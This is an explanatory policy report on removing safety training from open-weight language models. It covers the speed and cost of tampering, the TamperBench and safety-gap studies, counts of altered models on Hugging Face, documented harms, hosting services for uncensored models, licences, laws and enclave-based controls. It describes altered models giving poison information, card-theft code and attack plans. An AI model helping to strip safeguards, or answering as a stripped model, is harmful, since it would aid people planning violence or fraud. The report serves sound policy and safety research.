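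## How easily safeguards come off and how far altered models have spread

A download of an open-weight model contains the weights and no scaffolding, so running the model without a filter takes no effort. Nobody knows how many people run these models with one.

Unlike skipping the scaffolding, tampering weakens the refusals that the developer trained into the weights, and it used to take an expert. Someone who tampers with a model may still put a guard model around the altered copy.

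| What a person does | Safeguards missing afterwards | Skill needed | Extra time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the original weights without scaffolding | Filters, reviews and limits on tools | Enough to run any downloaded model | None |
| Tampers with a copy | Learned refusals, plus the scaffolding unless the person adds some | Formerly an expert's, now little for many models | From a few minutes to days, often at low cost |
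| Downloads a copy that someone else altered | The same | Enough to run any downloaded model | None |

### Ten minutes for one model

In May 2026, the *Financial Times* and the AI security company Alice tested altered versions of models from Meta and Google. The resulting article, reprinted in the Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, reports that the *Financial Times* removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than 10 minutes with a free tool and no specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions about poisons that the original had refused to answer. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote code for stealing credit card details.

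The article does not report how many requests were made or whether experts checked the answers. The test therefore shows that the refusals had stopped, but not that the answers would have worked. Google replied that this kind of tampering is "a known technical challenge facing all open models". Meta declined to comment.

The tool's creator told the newspaper that he had removed the safeguards from Google's newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Alice's chief executive, Noam Schwartz, says in WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* that this once took a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, and now takes an internet connection and a laptop costing about $400. Both men have reasons to stress how easy it is, since one made the tool and the other sells safety testing. But Kawin Ethayarajh, who studies AI at the University of Chicago's business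 school, told the *Financial Times* that removing safeguards had become much easier for the average person.

Removing safeguards takes more work on bigger models. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article in the counter-terrorism journal *CTC Sentinel*, cites researchers who cut a 70-billion-parameter model's refusal rate to about 1% for less than $200. It also reports that people have removed the safeguards from large open models within days of release, and that someone has removed them from Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. At that size the result is less certain, and the altered model may perform worse than the original. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and when the article appeared nobody outside its developer could say how well its safeguards would hold.

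### Twenty-one models under nine kinds of tampering

*TamperBench*, a study led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit research group FAR.AI, compared how well different models resist tampering, which a press test of one tool can't show. It covered 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Sixteen were ordinary models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families. The other five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that various researchers had trained to be harder to misuse or tamper with.

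The team tampered with each model in nine ways. Some imitated a person who wants harmful answers, and others imitated a business that fine-tunes a model on harmless data. For each pairing of model and method, the team tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result.

An automated judge scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, depending on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. A vague answer scores lower than a detailed one, so a score of 0.74 doesn't mean that the model complied with 74% of requests.

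The researchers also counted an altered model only if its score on a general knowledge test had fallen by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, the search could pick a model that complies with every request but retains little knowledge. In one case, when they removed the limit, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 59% to 18%.

Within the limit, at least one kind of tampering pushed every model above 0.74. The ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Some of them had little protection to begin with, since Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before any tampering.

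Two of the five hardened models did somewhat better than the rest:

- TAR, which trains a model against simulated tampering, lowered the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76. But the TAR model got only about 18% on the knowledge test before any tampering, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version. Eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.
- CRL, which changes how the model represents harmful material internally, kept its knowledge. It reduced the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but deliberate tampering made it almost exactly as harmful as the ordinary version.

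CRL might therefore help the clinic if it fine-tuned a model on its old letters. It would do almost nothing about the stranger.

The team also applied seven defences to three models itself, with little success. Some of these defences had been designed for weaker tampering, so the researchers also tested milder tampering, with fewer steps and very little harmful data. They tuned two defences for this test. One of them, Booster, cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but full-strength tampering still produced scores of at least 0.82 against both. A developer who tested only mild tampering could truthfully report a large improvement and still release a model whose safeguards a determined person could remove.

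In a smaller set of trials, larger models were no more resistant to tampering. One kind of tampering reached 0.86 on Qwen3-32B and 0.93 on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, slightly higher than on the 8-billion-parameter models from the same families.

The study tested only refusals, so it does not affect O'Brien and colleagues' results on filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data. The judge's scores also correlated only moderately, between 0.54 and 0.71, with three other measures of harmful behaviour. Because the results were so similar across model families and methods, neither limitation gives much reason to think refusals are hard to remove.

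In the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, researcher Sirisha Rambhatla calls the results "sobering" but says the weaknesses may not be unique to open models. She still considers open-weight models essential to research and accountability.

### What removal exposes as models grow

A stripped model can only give away what it knows. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how this changes with size, using Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. They estimated each model's dangerous capability as

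capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions about harmless facts related to weapons or cyberattacks that the model gets right. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that it answers. The safety gap is the model's capability after its safeguards are removed minus its capability before.

Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology, while versions with their safeguards removed complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, which rose with model size from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest.

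If removal raised compliance from 5% to 95% for both models (the measured rates varied), the smallest model's score would rise from 0.03 to 0.52, a gap of about 0.50, and the largest's from 0.04 to 0.81, a gap of about 0.77. The two look almost equally safe before removal, so tests on intact models are a poor guide to the risk of releasing them. Dombrowski and colleagues found no evidence in public documents that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI ran such tests on gpt-oss later that year.

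The measure is crude. A model that guessed at random would get a quarter of the questions right, so with 95% compliance it would score 0.24. Correcting for guesses would lower both gaps, but the smaller model's would shrink by a larger proportion, so the gap would appear to grow more steeply with model size. More seriously, picking the right answer from a list is much easier than guiding someone through laboratory work. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their figures may overestimate the danger, and they tested only two families of models.

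Before any tampering, Llama 3.3, the model the *Financial Times* stripped of its safeguards in its test, complied with dangerous requests much more often than other Llama 3 models. It may therefore have been an easier target than most.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The consequences of easy removal depend on how capable the downloadable models are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that they trail the best closed models by less than a year, which is consistent with the historical range of six to 12 months reported in The Irish Times. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag at "only several months", but it relies on a 2025 analysis rather than a new measurement.

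A single figure also does not show differences between subjects. Kimi K3 was strong overall but well behind the best American models in computer attacks. *Guardrails Under Test* cites a joint British and American government evaluation in which K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American systems. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write code that exploits software flaws, so a tamperer would have had little to remove for that kind of task.

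Anthropic said in April 2026 that its closed Claude Mythos model had found weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. If open models followed six to 12 months later, people could download a comparable model between October 2026 and April 2027. These dates are rough and may be too early, because K3's results suggest that open models lag further behind in attacks than in general ability.

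Developers can also lengthen the lag on purpose. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their latest models in late 2026. Removing a model's refusals doesn't restore skills it lacks. They also report that Alibaba announced its newest Qwen model without publishing the weights.

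### Counting altered models

Hugging Face listed about 600 models altered by one popular method in 2024 and more than 6,000 by the end of May 2026, according to WXXI News. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, published on November 11, reports a count of more than 6,500 for July. His count covers three labels that uploaders use for models without safeguards, so it may include models that the earlier count left out. The extra 500 therefore aren't good evidence of growth between May and July, but the tenfold rise since 2024 is too large to explain by a difference in labels.

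The creator of the tool used in the *Financial Times* test told the newspaper that people had made more than 3,500 altered models with the tool since its release in 2025, and that those models had 13 million downloads. The article mentions no independent check of either number.

Even correct counts would be a poor guide to how many people use altered models, just as they are for guard models. The same altered model can appear on several pages, in versions for different computers, and the counts exclude people who alter a model and never upload it.

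Download counts also don't measure what people do with the models. If one download in 10,000 led to a serious crime, 13 million downloads would mean 1,300 crimes. At one in a million, they would mean 13. Nobody has the data to choose between these rates, because the models run on private computers and send nothing back to their developers.

Many alterations have nothing to do with crime, and a censor's rules are as easy to remove from the weights as a safety team's. Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba’s AI to say things China usually censors* describes how Nous Research, a laboratory in Texas, retrained Qwen3.8-27B to stop it from repeating the Chinese government's views. By the laboratory's own measurements, answers containing propaganda fell from 22% to 1%, and the model performed tasks as well as before. Nous Research called the cost "insignificant" compared with that of the original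 training.

Police may use altered models to simulate terrorist attacks, and security researchers use them to study criminals' methods. According to WXXI News, several people on X said they used theirs to make pornography. The tool's creator objects to a few companies deciding what AI may say.

### What harm people have documented

There is little evidence that altered models have hurt people. WXXI News reports that a person in a chat room for ISIS supporters claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted AI to make scam calls got a recommendation for the same removal tool. These cases show that people with bad aims are interested in altered models, but not that an altered model helped anyone commit a crime.

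The larger figures don't separate altered models from intact ones. Tech Against Terrorism, the organisation behind *Guardrails Under Test*, has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI assisted. They involved at least 11 tools and more than 70 deaths. The article doesn't attribute any of them to an altered model. People have also planned violence with popular hosted chatbots whose safeguards were in place.

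The clearest case involving open weights is from October 2026, when the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Ding and Anderson don't say whether the hackers had altered the model, so the case is evidence of harm from an open-weight model, but not from removing its safeguards.

The hackers may not have needed to remove any safeguards. Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, for help with terrorist activities, and the models fully refused only 57% of the time. Two of the models had been stripped of their safety training, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. The article gives no separate rates for the original versions of those two, so we can't tell how much removing the training increased compliance. The test was also a pilot that made one request at a time and didn't try again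 after a refusal.

Some altered models are dangerous to the people who download them. The Japanese technology news site Gigazine reports, in *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, that a security researcher scanned more than 3 million repositories on Hugging Face and found malicious code in five models advertised as uncensored. Two of them, uploaded by the same account in November 2026, sent out passwords saved in the user's browser and could record from a webcam. Five is a tiny share of the thousands of altered models on the site, but people looking for a model that never refuses may not be very careful about who made it.

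The lack of documented cases is only mildly reassuring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that systematic data on AI harms remain limited for most risks, and the problem is worse for downloaded models. A company that hosts a chatbot can search its logs after a crime, but if the model ran on a private laptop, investigators usually have to find the laptop before they can look for records of its use.

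### Who has the skill, and who has a reason

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, however, that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. Its concern is malicious people who are motivated to do so. This supports Tse and colleagues' case for supplying scaffolding with a model even though users can switch it off. Most of the clinic's staff will use whatever the administrator has installed and would never think to look for an altered copy.

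Lack of skill is less of an obstacle to getting around safeguards when people can use copies that others have already altered. Ordinary users probably keep the default safeguards more because they have little reason to remove them than because they don't know how.

The largest models have been harder to misuse privately because they need expensive machines. A company can remove that obstacle by running an altered model on its own servers and selling access to it. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that a startup in Palo Alto already does this. The startup's customers use the model through a web browser or a programming interface, so they need neither the hardware nor the skill to run it. Its latest product is a version of Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3, launched about a month after the original.

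The company offers an optional moderation layer in which customers set their own rules, but it also keeps a few limits in place. In Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, a spokesperson says the company's models won't write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. The company told reporters it was working on preventing violence, but it had no robust identity checks at launch.

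The company hosts the model, so it could monitor its customers, but it promises on its product page, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, to retain nothing they send or receive. If it keeps that promise, it will have no conversations to examine when someone reports a crime. It could still close an account, but someone else would have to supply the evidence.

Its co-founder argues that defenders need to imitate attackers to "move as fast as possible". Hugging Face had a similar need in July 2026, when hosted models refused to analyse the attack on its systems. According to SC Media, some security firms find such services valuable for advanced testing, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models. Critics expect people to use the service for harm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations finds it "alarming" that American companies can sell access to dangerous capabilities without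 regulation.

With this service, nearly all the protection has to come from the external filter, and the customer decides whether to have one. The clinic could face a similar choice with a model it runs itself. Suppose the model keeps refusing when nurses ask about overdoses, so the administrator replaces it with an altered copy and relies on the guard model to screen patients' messages. If the guard misses 10% of dangerous requests and the original model would have refused 80% of those, then 2% got an answer before the switch and nearly 10% would after it. These figures are invented and assume that the two safeguards fail independently. The nurses would get their answers, but the administrator would need a much better guard to keep patients as safe as before.

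## Who can keep safeguards in place after release

The clinic's administrator can replace the original model with an altered copy, and the original model's developer will never know. Other parties may have more influence over him, such as the company that rents him a server, the website he downloads from, a regulator, or a developer that supplies its model in encrypted form. These parties differ in what they can see, what they can require, and how easily someone can avoid them.

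### What developers can require

A developer can attach conditions to a download. Many publish an acceptable use policy, which, as Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains, lists the content that users may not generate and the fields in which they may not use the model. The terms of three well-known open-weight models differ widely:

| Model | Licence | Limits on use | Removing safeguards |
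|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (Meta) | Meta's own | A long list of banned uses, including military ones | Forbidden |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Apache 2.0, a standard software licence | A short policy that asks users to obey the law | Not mentioned |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MIT, another standard software licence | None | Not mentioned |

Uploading a version of Llama 4 with its safeguards removed therefore breaks Meta's terms, but DeepSeek-R1's licence allows the same change. None of the three licences requires deployers to run a guard model.

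If someone breaks the terms of Meta's licence, Meta can end it and that person must then delete the model, but Meta first has to find out about the breach. *Beyond the Binary*, a policy paper from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, gives the example of Chinese researchers who allegedly used Llama models for military purposes although the licence prohibited it. The paper concludes that legal protections offer little practical security once the weights are public. No developer appears to have sued anyone for stripping a model's safeguards.

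Licences probably have more effect on organisations with lawyers. A hospital that buys software will usually check whether the supplier had the right to use the model inside it. A licence could also give a developer grounds to ask a model hub to take down altered copies. Hugging Face accepts takedown notices from owners of intellectual property, although it is unsettled whether copyright covers model weights.

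### Companies that run models for others

Hosting companies have much more control. A host runs the open-weight model on its own servers, so it can use a guard model that customers can't delete to screen every request and response. An open-weight model accessed through that host can be as well protected as a closed one.

Hosts don't always use this control. Hugging Face's Spaces service lets people try models on its servers. In June 2026, the European non-profit AI Forensics tested nine of the most popular image-editing Spaces by giving them a computer-generated picture of a woman and asking for a topless version. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reports that seven of the nine complied. Only 3% of the Spaces AI Forensics audited checked their output, although Hugging Face's rules ban sexual images of people who have not consented. AI Forensics'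 *Unmoderated by Design* says that Hugging Face hosts and powers such tools directly.

AI Forensics also set up its own Space, which collected requests without producing images. In a week it received 1,081 requests. About 790 were sexual, and roughly 50 of those targeted a minor. The researchers could count the requests because they ran the service.

The audit covered image models, and filters for text may be easier or harder to build. But hosts have the same control over both kinds of model, and in both cases the main limit is that customers can leave. Someone who dislikes one host's filter can switch to a host that makes filtering optional, such as the Palo Alto startup that sells access to an altered GLM-5.3, or download the weights and run the model without a host.

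A compulsory filter might suit a clinic that didn't mind sending its records to another company, because a busy administrator couldn't switch it off. But the clinic would need the host to make exceptions for nurses and would have to rely on the host's promises about what happens to patients' messages. Hugging Face had trouble with other companies' compulsory filters while investigating the July attack.

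### What a model hub removes and leaves up

A hub that only distributes files sees much less than a host. It knows who uploaded a model, how they described it and how often people downloaded it, but not what anyone did with it afterwards. It can delete the file or close the uploader's account.

ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an archive of the hub's rules, shows a version dated April 2025 that was still in force in October 2026. That version reserves both of these powers. One clause requires users, before they upload anything, to take steps to minimise the risk that others will use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Someone who uploads a language model stripped of its refusals has probably not met that duty. However, ConductAtlas labels the clause as applying to Australian users, so it may not bind everyone.

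In November 2026, Hugging Face removed one model that its uploader had marketed for cyberattacks, but Stokel-Walker found that it still hosted many others without safeguards. The marketing may explain the difference, because staff can quickly recognize an advertisement for a hacking tool, whereas the label "uncensored" could describe a model for novelists, police trainers or criminals. Under its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy, the code-sharing site GitHub similarly considers how a project is configured and marketed, among other things, before deciding whether it breaks the rules on extremist or sexual material. Such rules work against uploaders who advertise a harmful purpose, but an uploader can get around them by writing a blander description.

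A hub could test the models instead. *Beyond the Binary* counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face in July 2025. If it took five minutes to send each one a set of dangerous requests and score the replies, 100 machines could test them all in about a week. Five minutes is a guess, and the largest models would take much longer. Deciding what to do with the results would be harder than running the tests, because some original models from respectable developers also refuse very little.

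Hugging Face already scans uploads for malicious code, using a tool from the security company Protect AI. *Beyond the Binary* reports that the tool has helped identify vulnerabilities in thousands of models. The scan protects people who download models, but a model that will answer any request can still pass it.

Removal also tends to be partial and late. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reports that Hugging Face took down some tools for making fake nude images after journalists wrote about them, but left many others up. Most users named in the earlier investigation still appeared to have accounts.

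Even a thorough hub can remove models only from its own site, so takedowns mainly hinder casual users. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people in 2025 under pressure from its payment processors. Its users had already begun organising to save the models, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how they copied them to Hugging Face. The payment processors had succeeded where campaigners had not, but only on the site that needed their services. An NPR article republished by WXXI News reports that the creator of the removal tool used in the *Financial Times* test is working to keep it available if platforms take altered models down.

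### What the law asks, and of whom

Lawmakers can compel companies to act when they otherwise would not. The EU AI Act places most of its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, the company that puts the model on the market. A provider must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. It must also write technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model, but Article 53 waives this requirement for models released under a free and open-source licence.

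The waiver doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls into this category. Under Article 55, providers of these models, even if they publish the weights, have to test them, including with hostile inputs, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A voluntary code of practice adds detail. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the code concentrates on safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to downstream users because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release.

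People who modify a model can also become providers. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at one third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. Someone who strips that model's refusals in ten minutes, on a machine that performs 10^14 operations a second, uses 6 × 10^16 operations, less than a hundred-millionth of the threshold. The test makes sense for finding companies that have in effect built a new model, but it misses the most worrying modifications, which need hardly any computing.

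The American state laws have the same gap. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Making a model available for others to modify or copy counts as deployment under the act, so a developer can't avoid it by publishing weights. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also targets large developers. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that from 2028 the law will require frontier developers with revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits and publish summaries.

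These laws could therefore reach a company such as Meta or Google that publishes a sufficiently large model, but not a hobbyist who alters it. They also don't require everyone who downloads the model to keep a filter running. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House, would replace the three states' frontier safety laws with federal rules on risk plans, incident reports and independent review. The bill would place the lightest duties on companies that only use other firms' AI tools.

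Once the EU AI Act's high-risk provisions apply, deployers whose use counts as high-risk, such as sorting emergency patients, will have to follow the provider's instructions and arrange for human oversight. A regulator could enforce these duties against a clinic because it has an address, a licence to practise and patients who can complain. Ordinary criminal law covers a stranger who misuses the model, but usually only after he has used it to hurt or defraud someone.

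### What Congress did after seeing altered models

On April 22, 2026, members of the US House of Representatives typed questions into altered models at a closed-door demonstration. Researchers from NCITE, a counter-terrorism centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha with funding from the Department of Homeland Security, ran the session. They asked an intact model and an altered one to plan an attack on a public celebration. The intact model refused, and the altered one gave step-by-step instructions. Andrew Garbarino, chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, asked how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds, according to a Politico article the committee reprinted in *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026).

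The session showed convincingly that the refusals were gone, but it was not designed to test whether the plans would have worked or how much they added to what a search engine would find. On September 1, NCITE returned with seven laptop stations for a demonstration open to all of Congress. One visitor, Representative Don Bacon, hadn't known such models existed, according to NCITE (2026).

Several measures followed, though the demonstration wasn't necessarily the cause:

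- Garbarino and the chairman of the House committee on China opened an investigation into Chinese-developed models in April.
- At a hearing in June, Ogles, who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, warned that protections vanish when a foreign adversary copies an American model, strips out its safeguards and releases it.
- On November 10, two members introduced the American AI Security Act. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models for a review, normally of 30 days, before release or after substantial modifications.
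- Also in November, Republicans on the Homeland Security Committee introduced four bills. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* lists their subjects as a board to investigate major cyber incidents, security for AI agents on federal systems, the Department of Homeland Security's role in protecting the IT sector, and a scheme to recruit AI experts.
- On November 20, the investigation ended with 12 recommendations. Al-Ahed News' *US Lawmakers Push to Ban Chinese AI Models in Federal Systems*, which relays agency reports, says they include banning Chinese models from federal government work and removing them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure.

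Lawmakers had watched altered models from both American and foreign developers, but much of what followed concerned where a model was made. A government office that replaced a Chinese model with an American one would avoid some risks of spying or hidden faults, but it could still run the American model without a filter. As ExecutiveGov describes them, none of the four committee bills deals with removing a model's safeguards or sharing the altered model.

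The American AI Security Act comes closest, because it would apply before release, while the developer can still withhold the weights. It would do less about later changes. Even if removing refusals counted as a substantial modification, an anonymous uploader would be unlikely to submit the modified model to the National Security Agency before publishing it. Congress has also been slow. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills the House Science Committee approved in July had reached the House floor.

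### Encrypting weights so that they run only with a filter

Engineers can try to make the filter a condition of running the model. This takes encrypted weights and a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. With the clinic as the customer, it could work like this:

1. The developer sends the clinic an encrypted copy of the weights, which is useless without a key.
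2. The clinic loads a program into the enclave. The program contains the code that runs the model and the guard model that checks its answers.
3. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the program, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code, and signs it with a secret built into the hardware. This signed statement is called an attestation.
4. The developer's server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the version it approved. If both are right, it sends the key.
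5. The enclave decrypts the weights internally. Patients' messages go in, and only answers that have passed the guard come out.

If the administrator deletes the guard model, the fingerprint changes and the key never arrives. The patients' records can stay in the building because the developer needs to see only the attestation.

A pilot in August 2026 tested much of this technology for another purpose. AVERI, a non-profit institute for auditing AI, wanted to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without showing Google its questions, and Google did not want to hand over the weights. According to MINT Research, both sides approved the code in advance, and the encrypted questions and weights then went into an enclave on Google's servers. Each side wanted to keep some of its code secret, so the engineers restricted the hidden parts to a list of approved operations, none of which could send data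 out over the network.

The evaluation ran, and AVERI gave Google a confidential report. But Google could not rebuild the whole model from code that AVERI could inspect, so AVERI had to accept some parts unseen. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. According to the technical report, the extra computing was under 5%, based on Nvidia's measurements. Most of the expense was in legal agreements and code review.

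The pilot is good evidence that a company can run a commercial model inside an enclave under terms that two parties have agreed, but it involved neither a safety filter nor an operator who wanted to remove one. It ran on one graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need at least 18 such chips even at half a byte per parameter, and enclaves that span many machines are still the project's next goal. In a clinic, the person the hardware is meant to restrain would have physical possession of it, and so more opportunity to attack it than a remote cloud customer has.

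Attestation shows only that the approved filter is running in the enclave. A filter that misses half of the dangerous requests would still pass attestation.

Encryption and enclaves don't help with models that are already public. Someone who has downloaded Llama has an unencrypted copy, so they need no key and have no reason to use an enclave. The method protects models that have only ever left the developer in encrypted form, and a single decrypted copy on the internet would end that protection. Rivals can also imitate a model without its weights by training another model on its answers, which House investigators accuse some Chinese developers of doing.

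The clinic would also give up the ability to fine-tune the model or change the filter without the developer's approval, and the model would stop working if the developer stopped issuing keys. *Beyond the Binary* mentions a related method, Deep-Lock, in which people can modify a model only with a key from the developer. The paper describes such methods as early-stage and technically demanding.

### Releasing models in tiers

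*Beyond the Binary* would decide how open each model should be before anyone publishes it. Public AI safety institutes would work with specialists in fields such as biology to set risk thresholds and tests. Developers would then choose among several kinds of release:

- Most models could remain open to everyone.
- For a model above the thresholds that is still valuable to science, the developer would let only verified researchers download it, much as UK Biobank does with medical data.
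- Other users could work with a model in a sandbox, which lets them run experiments without ever holding the weights.
- A model that nobody can release safely would stay closed.

The paper's best argument is that developers apply very different standards. In 2025, Anthropic put extra protections on its closed Claude Opus 4 because the model might help people make weapons. A few weeks later, DeepSeek's downloadable R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. The paper acknowledges that those benchmarks don't measure that risk, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous. But one company's protections do little to reduce the risk if another company publishes an equivalent model without them.

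Tiers would therefore need wide international agreement, which doesn't exist. Some tiers also protect against mistakes better than others. To use invented figures, if 500 verified researchers each hold a copy and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that at least one copy leaks that year is about 92%. Researchers who use a model in a sandbox never hold the weights, so they can't leak them through carelessness. A sandbox seems much the better choice for the most dangerous models, although it rules out some research on their internals.

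According to the paper, these arrangements cost money. Somebody has to check applications, run the servers and watch for misuse. If a developer received 2,000 applications a year and spent three hours on each, it would need three or four full-time staff for the checks alone. Meta could easily afford that, but a university group that publishes models on a small budget might not be able to.

A more difficult objection is about who controls access. Whoever defines a "credentialed researcher" also decides who is left out, and people at well-known universities will qualify more easily than a doctor in a small town or a programmer in a country with no safety institute. The removal tool's creator told NPR that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful would preserve the existing power structure "forever". *Beyond the Binary* also raises the possibility that some models will become too capable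 for any open tier, leaving most of the world without access, and accepts that this may be the safest course. It suggests that developers who care about openness should help people adopt the open models that already exist. That would probably be enough for the clinic, since drafting letters doesn't require the most capable model.

The paper describes TAR, a kind of tamper-resistant training, as promising, but TAR later did poorly in *TamperBench*.

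The paper also predicts that some safeguards will fail and recommends that governments prepare by setting up teams to track crimes that involve AI, rehearsing for attacks, and checking more carefully who buys laboratory equipment and the ingredients for dangerous substances. A laboratory supplier can refuse an order without knowing which model the buyer used or whether it had a filter. Fraud and computer attacks don't require these purchases, so banks and the people who maintain software would have to stop them.
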